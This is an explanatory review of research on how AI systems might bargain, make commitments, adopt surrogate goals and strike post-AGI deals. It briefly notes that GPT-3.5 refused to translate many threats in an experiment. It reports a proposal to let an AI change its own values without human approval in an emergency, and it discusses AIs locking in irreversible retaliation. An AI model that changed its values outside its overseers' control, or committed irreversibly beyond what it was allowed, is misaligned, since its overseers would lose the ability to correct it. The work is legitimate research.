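DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a simple example of the danger. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either notices that the demands conflict.

Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs are competing for a resource worth 100. If both commit to incompatible demands, the resulting war leaves each with 10 on average. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. An AI that expects to get 40 by waiting will commit whenever it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the other already has. If both reason this way, both commit and each gets 10 on average.

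DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), divides such a dispute between two AIs, Alice and Bob, into two phases. In the bargaining phase, each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or fighting. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would.

Each AI chooses beforehand a bargaining program that determines these reports and can take the other side's program as an input. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree. The bargaining phase starts once each AI knows which program the other has committed to.

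Until then, an AI can act in three ways. It can commit to limits on its program without choosing the program, for instance by ruling out any share below 50% or by handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. It can open or close a channel that would tell it about the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust. Or it can prepare, by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

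An AI can benefit from refusing to look at another agent's commitments while it prepares its own. Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to credibly. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand, hoping she will adjust to it. If she shows him that she won't look until her program is ready, he has less reason to do this. But Bob can also refuse to look, and then both choose without seeing the other's choice.

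In the model, deciding to follow UDT counts as a commitment. The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, and it leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. It doesn't assume that the AIs commit at the same time or have accurate beliefs about each other.

### Three ways to avoid a clash, and how they fail

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why two AIs with these abilities would ever make incompatible demands when there seem to be three easy ways to avoid them.

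Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee this and add a clause that demands more if Bob has looked, because an AI that looks first probably intends to adapt to what it sees and so is likely to give way. Suppose her program demands 70 if Bob has looked, and Bob could instead commit to demanding 50 without looking. Looking gets him 30 for certain. Not looking gets him 50 if her program accepts an even split and 10 if it doesn't, so he prefers not to look if he thinks her program is more likely than not to accept. Players in the Copenhagen experiment faced a similar choice, and those who looked at a demand earned less when the other side knew they would look. Even if Alice can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once Bob has visited it.

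Bob could also choose without looking but have his program lower its demand if the two demands clash, for example from 50 to 30. Alice then has a reason to add a clause that demands 70 from any program with such a rule. Bob gets 30 again, and he again prefers a firm demand if he thinks she would probably accept 50. The same problem arises in the 60% case. An AI that promises to withdraw its demand after a clash gives the other AI a reason to make a high demand.

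Finally, Alice and Bob might reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Each would then make a fair demand, confident that the other would too. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough, because two AIs with the same theory can still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or approximate the theory's ideal in different ways.

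In the 2023 piece on confusions about game theory, DiGiovanni also doubts that AIs will all discover one best way to bargain. How well a method works depends on the counterparts an AI meets, and AIs with different histories meet different counterparts. AIs may also have to bargain over high stakes before they are capable enough to converge on one method.

The same piece argues that refusing unfair demands some of the time, as Yudkowsky recommends, isn't a full solution either. The rule assumes that the other side will read the agent's policy and choose its best response. But an agent that follows the rule has decided not to adapt to the other side, and the other side may have decided the same. Being open-minded doesn't help if both sides understand the situation and still prefer not to adapt.

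DiGiovanni shows only that nothing guarantees compatible demands, not that clashes are inevitable or even common. Fair demands are usually less risky than greedy ones, because more agents accept them.

### Why more thought may not settle what the other side will do

Bob's choice in these examples depends on how likely Alice is to accept an even split. Game theorists usually avoid having to estimate this by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. That assumption rules out the failure at issue here, in which two AIs fight over incompatible demands, because each would have done better by giving way.

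*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how the assumption can fail. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants name the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. An assistant can submit a stubborn program, which always names its own principal's favorite slot, or a flexible program, which names the other side's favorite if the other program is stubborn and its own principal's favorite otherwise.

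If the first assistant assigns probability k to facing a flexible program, the stubborn program has an expected utility of 3k. The flexible program has an expected utility of 1 − k, because two flexible programs also clash. The stubborn program is better whenever k is above one quarter. If both assistants believe k is above one quarter, both submit the stubborn program and they fail to meet. Each has maximized its expected utility given a false belief about the other's program.

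DiGiovanni's main reply to the suggestion that capable AIs would form better beliefs is that each has a reason not to. An AI that learned enough about its counterpart for an equilibrium prediction to make sense might end up in an equilibrium that favored the other side, as Bob does when he looks at the server. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for expecting equilibrium that accounts for this.

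The AIs could still learn from each other's past behavior, and economists have proved that such learning leads to equilibrium under some conditions. But Bob's past decisions depended on his beliefs about how others reason, which he will have revised since. The earlier disputes may also have involved lower stakes or stronger outside enforcement. Alice therefore can't tell from this evidence how to extrapolate to the current dispute, and more than one reasonable prior fits what she has seen.

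DiGiovanni doubts that all rational agents can predict each other by introspection, because there are probably several clusters of them, and introspection gives accurate predictions only within a cluster. DiGiovanni also disputes the objection that people's behavior fits equilibrium models, since people often depart from them even in simple games. The usual extension of Nash equilibrium to private information doesn't help either, because it still assumes that each player knows how the other's strategy depends on that information.

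This makes poor calibration harder to fix than earlier cases suggested. A good study of counterparts could have corrected the negotiator who overrated a demand for $80, but Alice and Bob may both be avoiding the evidence that would settle the matter. DiGiovanni gives no measure of how far apart reasonable beliefs could be, and AIs that often bargain with each other over similar stakes might have little uncertainty left. But in a first encounter with very high stakes, a remedy that doesn't need an accurate estimate would be safer.

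### Giving commitments a waiting period

The Boomerang protocol delays the moment at which a commitment becomes binding. Agents publish their commitments on shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. Before a fixed delay runs out, each agent files a decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, encoded so that others can't read it, and reveals the decision after the delay. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from announcing in advance that they won't back down. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding earlier.

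Suppose two drivers in Chicken get 10 for daring when the other swerves, −20 for swerving alone and −100 for a crash, and the delay is one minute. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to dare. A second later Bob, who hasn't seen it yet, publishes the same commitment. If the commitments were binding at once, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can file the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine." She keeps hers, and he swerves.

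He could also keep his commitment and hope that Alice withdraws hers, but this beats swerving only if he thinks she is more than about 73% likely to do so. Alice published first and can't make her decision depend on his, so he has little reason to expect her to withdraw.

Another rule lets the later agent offer the earlier one a conditional deal. Bob might propose that both drivers stop and that he publicly declare Alice the braver of the two and pay her 1. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

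The protocol fixes the order of the commitments but gives each agent time to reconsider. During the delay, the two AIs that each demand 60% would discover that their demands conflict, and the later one could settle for 40%. They might also notice a conflict that neither had imagined when it committed, such as one between two ideas of fairness.

But the earlier agent still benefits from a demand it may have made with almost no thought. Agents still have a reason to race to publish first, and an agent that expects later ones to withdraw has a reason to demand more, as Alice does when Bob's program lowers its demand after a clash. The infrastructure must also make commitments outside it harder or less credible, which is probably the most difficult part. An agent might get around the secrecy rule by paying a trusted third party to file a decision the agent has already announced. To build a reputation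 for ruthlessness, it might also refuse to withdraw a later commitment.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's demand and changes only what happens when it conflicts with the other side's demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues build one around an ordinary program, called the default. If the other side doesn't use a renegotiation program, the agent follows its default. If both sides use one, each works out what would happen if the two defaults ran against each other. If that outcome is wasteful, and both programs name the same alternative that is at least as good for both sides, they carry out the alternative. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

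In an example from the research agenda, A and B are negotiating over the values they will give a successor AI. A demands 50% whatever happens, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but propose that, if the talks fail, each should try to take power without using one.

The two AIs that demand 60% could replace their war with a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the whole resource as it would have had of winning the war. If they are equally strong, each can then expect 50 from a clash instead of 10.

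Renegotiation programs make a bad estimate much less harmful. Suppose an AI thinks the other AI will back down nine times out of ten, but the true rate is three out of ten. It expects 55 from insisting on 60 but would get only 25 on average, when giving way would have got it 40. If both AIs use renegotiation programs, insisting gets it 53 on average at the true rate. The AI's prior is just as inaccurate, but acting on it no longer leads to war.

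A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who let representatives play on their behalf. They look for improvements that require no probabilities for how the representatives will play. But an agent's decision whether to use a program that implements an SPI still depends on its beliefs.

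DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well, by its own beliefs, if it turns its default into a renegotiation program. The proof assumes players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under that assumption, the result stays the same if the other side doesn't renegotiate or wants a different alternative, and can only improve if both want the same one.

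DiGiovanni argues for the assumption on the grounds that if Alice offers an alternative only to those who wouldn't bargain harder in response, Bob disqualifies himself by bargaining harder. By contrast, Alice could freely exploit Bob's rule of lowering his demand after any clash. DiGiovanni also rejects the argument that Bob should ignore all such offers because responding to them would amount to "moving second". Responding to an offer harms Bob only if it leads Alice to treat him worse, and that needs a separate argument.

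The assumption could still fail if counterparts who refuse to renegotiate take any use of SPIs as a sign of weakness. Suppose that counterparts back down from an insisting agent half the time. Against those that also renegotiate, a renegotiation program gains 40 in each clash, or 20 on average. If the others respond to the program by backing down only 40% of the time, it loses 5 on average against them. The program is then worth using if more than one counterpart in five renegotiates, so the agent still needs an estimate of that share, though a rough one is enough.

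### Keeping demands from rising

Another problem with milder conflicts is that an AI has less reason to give way if it knows a clash will probably end in a lottery. In the 60% case, the AI gets 40 for certain by giving way. The table shows how likely the other AI must be to back down before insisting is better.

| Chance that the other AI renegotiates | Average result of a clash | Insisting is better if the other backs down more often than |
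|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 60% |
| 25% | 20 | 50% |
| 50% | 30 | 33% |
| 75% | 40 | 0% |
| 90% | 46 | Always better |

The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni gives the example of a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, would back down from a real fight. Clippy considers Yudkowsky's procedure, in which the two sides make a series of offers, each slightly worse for both, until the offers meet. It reasons that Friendly will demand more once the threat of a costly war is gone, so it opts out.

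The agenda proposes two conditions that could reassure Clippy. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

An AI in the last row of the table can meet the first condition while violating the second. It insists on 60 from everyone, whether or not they renegotiate. Suppose it meets an AI that doesn't renegotiate and backs down only 30% of the time. Had the first AI known this in advance, it would have accepted 40, but its reliance on renegotiation leads to a war it would otherwise have avoided. CLR's researchers haven't settled which condition an agent needs to meet, or how it could prove what it would have demanded under other beliefs.

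### Agreeing on which improvement to use

The AIs can also disagree about which alternative to war to choose. If war leaves each with 10, both would do better with either an even lottery or a deal that gives one of them 85 and the other 15. Each AI could insist on the alternative that favors it, and they would then fight after all.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list every alternative it would accept, along with a rule for choosing the best outcome on both lists. In the meeting game, the first assistant can list slot 1 and every outcome that gives the second principal no more than 1. The second assistant makes the mirror-image list. Slot 3 is on both lists, so the principals meet then and get 1 each instead of nothing.

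The lists can depend on the other program, so the first assistant can offer slot 3 only when it wouldn't displace something better. It has a reason not to list outcomes better for the second principal than slot 1. If it listed them, the second assistant would gain by leaving slot 1 off its own list.

Under similar assumptions about punishment, this method guarantees each side at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome, which is roughly what it would get by giving in completely. In the dispute over 100 units, giving in completely is worth 0, less than the 10 an AI gets from war, so the guarantee adds nothing. If war left each AI with −50, the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. It therefore protects against catastrophe, and the AIs may have no incentive to go beyond it.

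Verification requires each AI to be able to read the other's code and check how it would have responded to different programs. The proofs also assume that both AIs choose independently. CLR has unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but hasn't fully checked it. According to the agenda, the published algorithm also needs repair, because it offers the minimum outcome unconditionally and so invites harder bargaining.

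In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify afterwards. The players commit to act in the real dispute according to the result of a game that has no stakes of its own, and then play that game.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful when someone carries them out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

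Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives the AI that negotiates for him an additional goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money, and makes it care as much about $100 burned as about $100 spent on ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's AI refuses and she carries out the threat, burning the money doesn't harm Bob.

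If the ads would cost Bob $1,000 and his AI refuses seven times out of ten, the switch saves him $700 per threat on average. Alice is no worse off, but she has no reason to switch. Bob can give her a reason by having his AI respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on ads. She then saves $1 whenever she carries out a threat.

This commits Bob only to having his AI treat the two kinds of threat alike. The AI can decide later how often to give in, and Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely threats are or how strong his position is. The scheme depends on Alice believing that the AI has the new goal. The goal may be easier to verify than how a program would have behaved under other circumstances, although the agenda treats this as an open question. If Alice doesn't notice the goal, she makes the same threats as before and gets the same responses.

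In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They prepared 101 scenarios in which someone makes either an ordinary threat or an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a directory listing and threatens either to spread damaging rumors or to burn its own money. A model succeeds if it gives in to both kinds of threat equally often.

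The researchers compared three main methods. One explained surrogate goals in the prompt, and another trained the model on examples. The third split the task into three steps, in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. Training best matched the model's responses to the two kinds of threat, the three-step method came close, and the prompt did much worse.

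They also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, since an AI with a surrogate goal shouldn't waste effort preventing every such loss. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and training changed them by about 9. The three-step method had little or no effect on general ability, whereas the prompt considerably lowered some models' scores.

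These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 scenarios gave usable answers. The models could only give in or refuse, but a real target might also respond with its own ads. The experiment also didn't include a threatener like Alice, who would have to believe in the goal and choose between threats, so it shows that a model can treat the two threats alike but not that threateners would switch.

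### Remedies that may have to come first

DiGiovanni warns that waiting to avoid the dangers of early commitment can also go wrong, because a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. Suppose Bob first decides how often to resist threats and plans to adopt the goal later. He can commit to refusing nearly all threats because he knows that future ones won't hurt him. Alice then has no reason to switch to harmless threats, and might not trust any later promise to treat them like ordinary ones. If Bob adopts the goal first, he can leave the decision to an AI that dislikes burned money as much as Bob dislikes the ads, and so has a reason not to refuse recklessly.

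The order might also matter for other SPIs. If agents have less reason to accept one from a party that moved second, an AI that waits too long could lose the chance to use it. Nobody has worked out when this happens, since the published proofs assume the agents choose independently.

Human developers could accidentally close off these options. They might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming misaligned. If a war then killed all the humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

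In the bargaining model, an agent should therefore consider committing early to a way of limiting the damage if demands clash, and choosing its own demands later. This still requires judgment from an inexperienced agent, but the decision is less delicate than choosing demands. The agent could also adopt a method that others won't accept, or wrongly conclude that it has to hurry with everything else too.

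### Testing current models

CLR plans to test whether current models make choices that close off SPIs. It will look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. It will also check whether models misunderstand explanations of SPIs, reject them because of faulty reasoning about the other side's incentives, or make high-stakes decisions without first using available time and tools to learn about them. CLR intends to start with chat conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then to more realistic simulations.

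They will also see whether simple measures help, such as giving a model material about SPIs. They are targeting clear mistakes because broader changes to how models bargain could have harmful side effects. For example, a model that learned to postpone every commitment might also postpone adopting the surrogate goal it needed to have in place first.

The agenda, published in April 2026, reports the researchers' anecdotal impression that current models were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with substantial context, though useful for some conceptual tasks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since published a short report on its first tests. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the testing workflow, the next steps and a rough idea of which mistakes are unambiguous. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* says that the group is building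 a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but that very limited staff capacity is holding back progress.

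## Agreements that are only possible before the parties know their position

Like surrogate goals, some ordinary agreements have to be made early. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning while neither knows whether lightning will strike, but they can't make that deal after a strike. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) to question the widely held view that people should put off lasting decisions about the world after AGI until they know more and have reflected on their values. The group argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share uncertainty, so people who wait until they are wiser lose the chance to make them.

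### Deals that depend on shared uncertainty

The main example is a treaty between the United States and China. Suppose both expect that, during a period of extremely fast AI progress, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so it values r units at log₁₀ r. With even odds, the race has an expected utility of 2 for each power, the same as 100 units for certain, while a treaty could give each 5,000 units.

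The surplus from a treaty is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to match its chances in the race. If the US wins with probability p, the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

This comes to 9,800 units when p is 50%, 6,016 when it is 90% and 879 when it is 99%. Both powers prefer an even split to the race when p is between about 8% and 92%.

Forethought also proves that waiting shrinks the surplus on average. Like Alice, the powers can't expect new information to raise or lower p on average. But a move in p away from 50% destroys more surplus than an equally large move toward 50% creates. If p starts at 50% and news will move it to either 10% or 90%, waiting shrinks the surplus by 3,784 units in both cases. Even a power with an 80% chance of winning should prefer to deal now, because the weaker side can compensate it out of the surplus that waiting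 would destroy.

These figures depend on how much the powers dislike risk. If each power's utility were the square root of its resources, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900, and both would accept an even split only if p were between roughly 30% and 70%. If they valued every unit equally, there would be no surplus.

The paper describes two other kinds of deal. In the first, the parties don't know how many resources there will be. Annie and a more cautious partner have an equal chance of both getting 100 units or both getting 10. The partner promises Annie 30 units if they get 100, and she promises the partner 8 if they get 10. Annie's expected total rises from 55 to 66, and the partner now values the gamble as much as a certain 35.5 units, up from 31.6. In the second, the parties are uncertain about a moral question. Ava thinks resources will do 100 times as much good if a certain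 moral theory is true, which has a 10% chance, while Ben values them equally either way. Each has 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is true, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is false. His expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers from 545 to about 1,040. They would need an arbiter to decide whether the theory is true, and Forethought suggests that a future AI could do this.

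### A promise that costs the winner

An invented example with simpler numbers shows why the parties must make such deals before they know the outcome. Two parties each have an even chance of receiving all of 100 units, and each values x units at the square root of x. They can agree beforehand that the winner will give half to the other.

| What both parties do after winning | Winner gets | Loser gets | Value to each beforehand |
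|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over 50 units | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Keep all 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Once they know who won, the winner compares 7.07 with 10 and refuses to share.

This is counterfactual mugging with a partner in place of the predictor. The winner gives up 2.93 and gets nothing back, because the promise would have benefited it only if it had lost. Its partner agreed to share only because it expected the same in return. These deals are possible because a party can keep to a policy after learning that it will lose by doing so, which is also what makes early policies dangerous. The winner shares after learning that it will lose 2.93, just as Alice dares after learning that she will lose 10. A party that always reconsidered in light of the facts would avoid Alice's crash, but nobody could rely on its promise to share.

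A court can enforce an agreement that a party would otherwise break after learning its position, which is why ordinary people can buy insurance without being updateless. Two updateless parties might not need a contract, since the winner could share afterwards if it was confident that the loser would have done the same. But every loser has a reason to claim that it would have shared, even if it wouldn't have.

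No court can make great powers keep their agreements. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals. According to Van den Hauwe (1997), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy, and Law and Economics*, the economist Viktor Vanberg made a similar point about constitutions, that people can have an interest in agreeing to a rule but not in obeying it later.

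The paper offers several replies. The powers could grow in step, so that no single violation would be decisive, and punish small violations as they happened. Each power could hand authority to AI systems that retaliate even when retaliation no longer helps, or that damage their own side if it cheats. The powers could also build a joint AI-controlled force to uphold the treaty. Forethought admits that one power might build the decisive technology in secret, but is more hopeful than not that such a deal could hold. However, a system that retaliates regardless is committed much as Alice is, and would enforce a mistaken treaty as firmly as a good one.

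### Which mistakes turn the deal into a loss

The table compares the even split with the gamble if the two parties are wrong about the odds, what they are dividing, or who else wants it. In the rows about odds, the figures are for the favored party.

| What the parties overlooked | Even split | Gamble | Effect of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.07 | 5 | +2.07 |
| There are only 25 units | 3.54 | 2.5 | +1.04 |
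| A third claimant wins everything one time in three | 4.71 | 3.33 | +1.38 |
| One party has a 60% chance of winning | 7.07 | 6 | +1.07 |
| One party has an 80% chance of winning | 7.07 | 8 | −0.93 |
| Fewer than 60 units are useless | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| A third claimant seizes divided units half the time, but never undivided ones | 3.54 | 5 | −1.46 |

If each party has an even chance of winning everything, agreeing beforehand to split the units equally is better whenever half of the units are worth more than half the value of all of them. This holds even if the parties are wrong about the total, provided they agreed on shares and not fixed amounts. A rival who might win everything makes the deal less beneficial, but it is still better than no deal.

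A mistake about the odds moves value from one party to the other. If one party's true chance of winning is 80%, an equal split leaves it 0.93 worse off than gambling and leaves the other 5.07 better off. A different split would still have suited both, since the favored party needs 64 of the 100 units to match its gamble and the other needs only 4. Mistakes can also prevent a good deal. If each party believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each values the gamble at 7.5 and half the units at only 7.07, so neither will accept an equal split.

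The worst errors are about how the situation works. If the units are useless in small lots, the deal guarantees that both parties get nothing of value. A third claimant is dangerous when its behavior depends on the deal. For example, it may fear a single strong owner but be able to defeat two weaker ones. The split is then worse than the gamble if the claimant succeeds more than 29% of the time. If the parties have never thought of this claimant, becoming aware of it helps them only before they sign.

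### Not knowing your position and not understanding the situation

The parties can make this deal because they don't know who will win, but not knowing whether small lots are useful adds nothing to the deal and can ruin it.

Economists who study constitutions rely on a similar distinction. According to Van den Hauwe, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people can agree on rules behind a "veil of uncertainty" because they can't foresee how a rule will affect them personally, so they judge it by how it works in general. Buchanan's standard example, according to Econlib, is liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves and about accidents, but not whether they will cause one or suffer one. *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice* (Vanberg and Buchanan, 1989) separates the role of people's interests in their choice of rules from the role of their theories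 about how the rules will work. Parties to an early deal should be uncertain about their future interests but have sound theories.

People have long experience of accidents, so they can have sound theories about them without knowing who will be in the next one. Agreements about advanced AI have no such record to draw on. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's legal report on contracts that must survive the arrival of advanced AI, describes three kinds of uncertainty about the future. Someone who tosses a coin knows the possible results but not which will occur. Someone who rolls an unseen die with an unknown number of sides doesn't even know which results are possible. Someone who knows they will be sent to Uzbekistan, but has never been there, knows what will happen but not what it will be like. Parties can easily write terms for each side of a coin, but the other two cases are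 much harder. The Forethought treaty depends on the first kind of uncertainty, but the powers would also face the other two.

The parties can't always learn general facts without also learning their own positions. Suppose they learn that future resources will go to whoever owns the most computing power. This fact names nobody, but if everyone knows who owns the most, it also reveals who will get the resources. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper, describes the same conflict in markets. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but reduces their opportunities to insure each other. When insurance between people is the better protection, the information can make society worse off, even if it is free and accurate.

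Suppose the two parties think there is a 10% chance that fewer than 60 units are useless. They could sign now, or first commission a study that will show whether this is so but may reveal who is going to win. Signing now gains them 0.9 × 2.07 − 0.1 × 5, or about 1.36, over the gamble. If the study were certain not to reveal the winner, waiting would gain them 1.86. Waiting is better as long as the chance that the study reveals the winner is below about 27%.

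If the parties had assumed zero instead of 10%, the study would have looked like a pure risk. Forethought's proof that waiting leaves the powers worse off has the same limitation, because the powers can learn only about p. They can't discover that they have misjudged the value of the resources or overlooked a third claimant.

The parties may also know more about their positions than the veil assumes. Econlib (2010) argues that a veil may apply to some constitutional rules, but that most aim to lock in existing political advantages. Private knowledge would cause trouble even without bad intentions. A party that secretly knows it has a 20% chance will gladly sign an even split, while one that knows it has an 80% chance will decline, so each side has reason to be suspicious of the other's willingness to sign. Forethought accepts that its parties would be behind only a partial veil.

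### What a clause for reopening the deal would cost

Forethought mainly worries that people would make these deals before they were wise enough. It distinguishes regretting a fair bet because you lost from later seeing that the bet was foolish when you made it. Societies don't let children take on debt, partly because children may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little money. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

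The parties could try to protect themselves with a clause for reopening the deal when they know more. But if either can reopen it at will, the winner will do so as soon as it wins, and the deal is again worth only 5. Renegotiation programs avoid this, since both sides must gain from any change. O'Keefe warns that parties to a reopened contract may fail to agree, or that the side whose position has improved may extract better terms. Forethought adds that if a treaty has an expiry date, the powers may race to be in the stronger position when it arrives. An expiry or review date can still make a treaty possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

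O'Keefe's remedy is to fix in advance a heavy payment that the stronger side owes if the talks fail. Forethought also suggests a cap, under which nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. Applied to the 100 units, both ideas come down to the winner handing over a smaller amount:

| Units the winner hands over | Value if the parties understood the situation | Value if fewer than 60 units are useless |
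|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 4.74 |
| 30 | 6.92 | 4.18 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0 |

A 10% cap keeps almost two thirds of the benefit, because the first few units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have nothing. It also reduces the loss caused by the mistake from 5 to 0.26. Parties who doubt their own understanding therefore do well to commit to a small transfer, although with a different value function the cap could give up much more of the benefit.

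Another safeguard is a judge who can cancel deals that were clearly mistaken from the start. Courts already do this in extreme cases, and Forethought suggests the parties could name a future AI model as judge. The winner will always ask for cancellation, so the judge has to tell a real mistake from regret at having to pay. If 10% of even splits are mistakes of the kind in the table, and the judge cancels 80% of them, giving the judge this power is worthwhile only if the judge also cancels fewer than about 21% of the sound ones.

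The paper recommends starting with a small set of the most promising deals, under strict safeguards, and gradually allowing more. It favors treaties between great powers, though it considers them the hardest to achieve, and suggests that diplomats start building frameworks for them. For private deals, it recommends testing whether people understand what they are signing. It considers stakes of present wealth safer than promises of future income, which common-law courts often won't enforce.

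In a comment on Forethought and finm's forum post of the summary (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed going further than escape clauses by having the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser actors to work out the terms. For the 100 units, the instruction might be "divide them as two well-informed parties would have agreed to before they knew who would win." A later judge could then use everything people had learned about small lots and third claimants while ignoring who had won, much as an open-minded updateless agent uses a new idea without updating on its position. But vague terms are hard to enforce. O'Keefe describes an American court that refused to enforce an author's and publisher's promise to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had no standard for measuring those efforts.

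Other commenters questioned whether the powers should divide the future at all. OscarD feared that two rival blocs would fight or waste resources, and suggested that the US and China jointly build one superintelligence in which both have influence. This joint system could also solve the enforcement problem, since the powers might have needed a joint AI to police their treaty anyway. Michael Dickens argued that if the two powers are willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. Such a pause could also keep the winner unknown for longer, giving both sides more time to study what they would be dividing.
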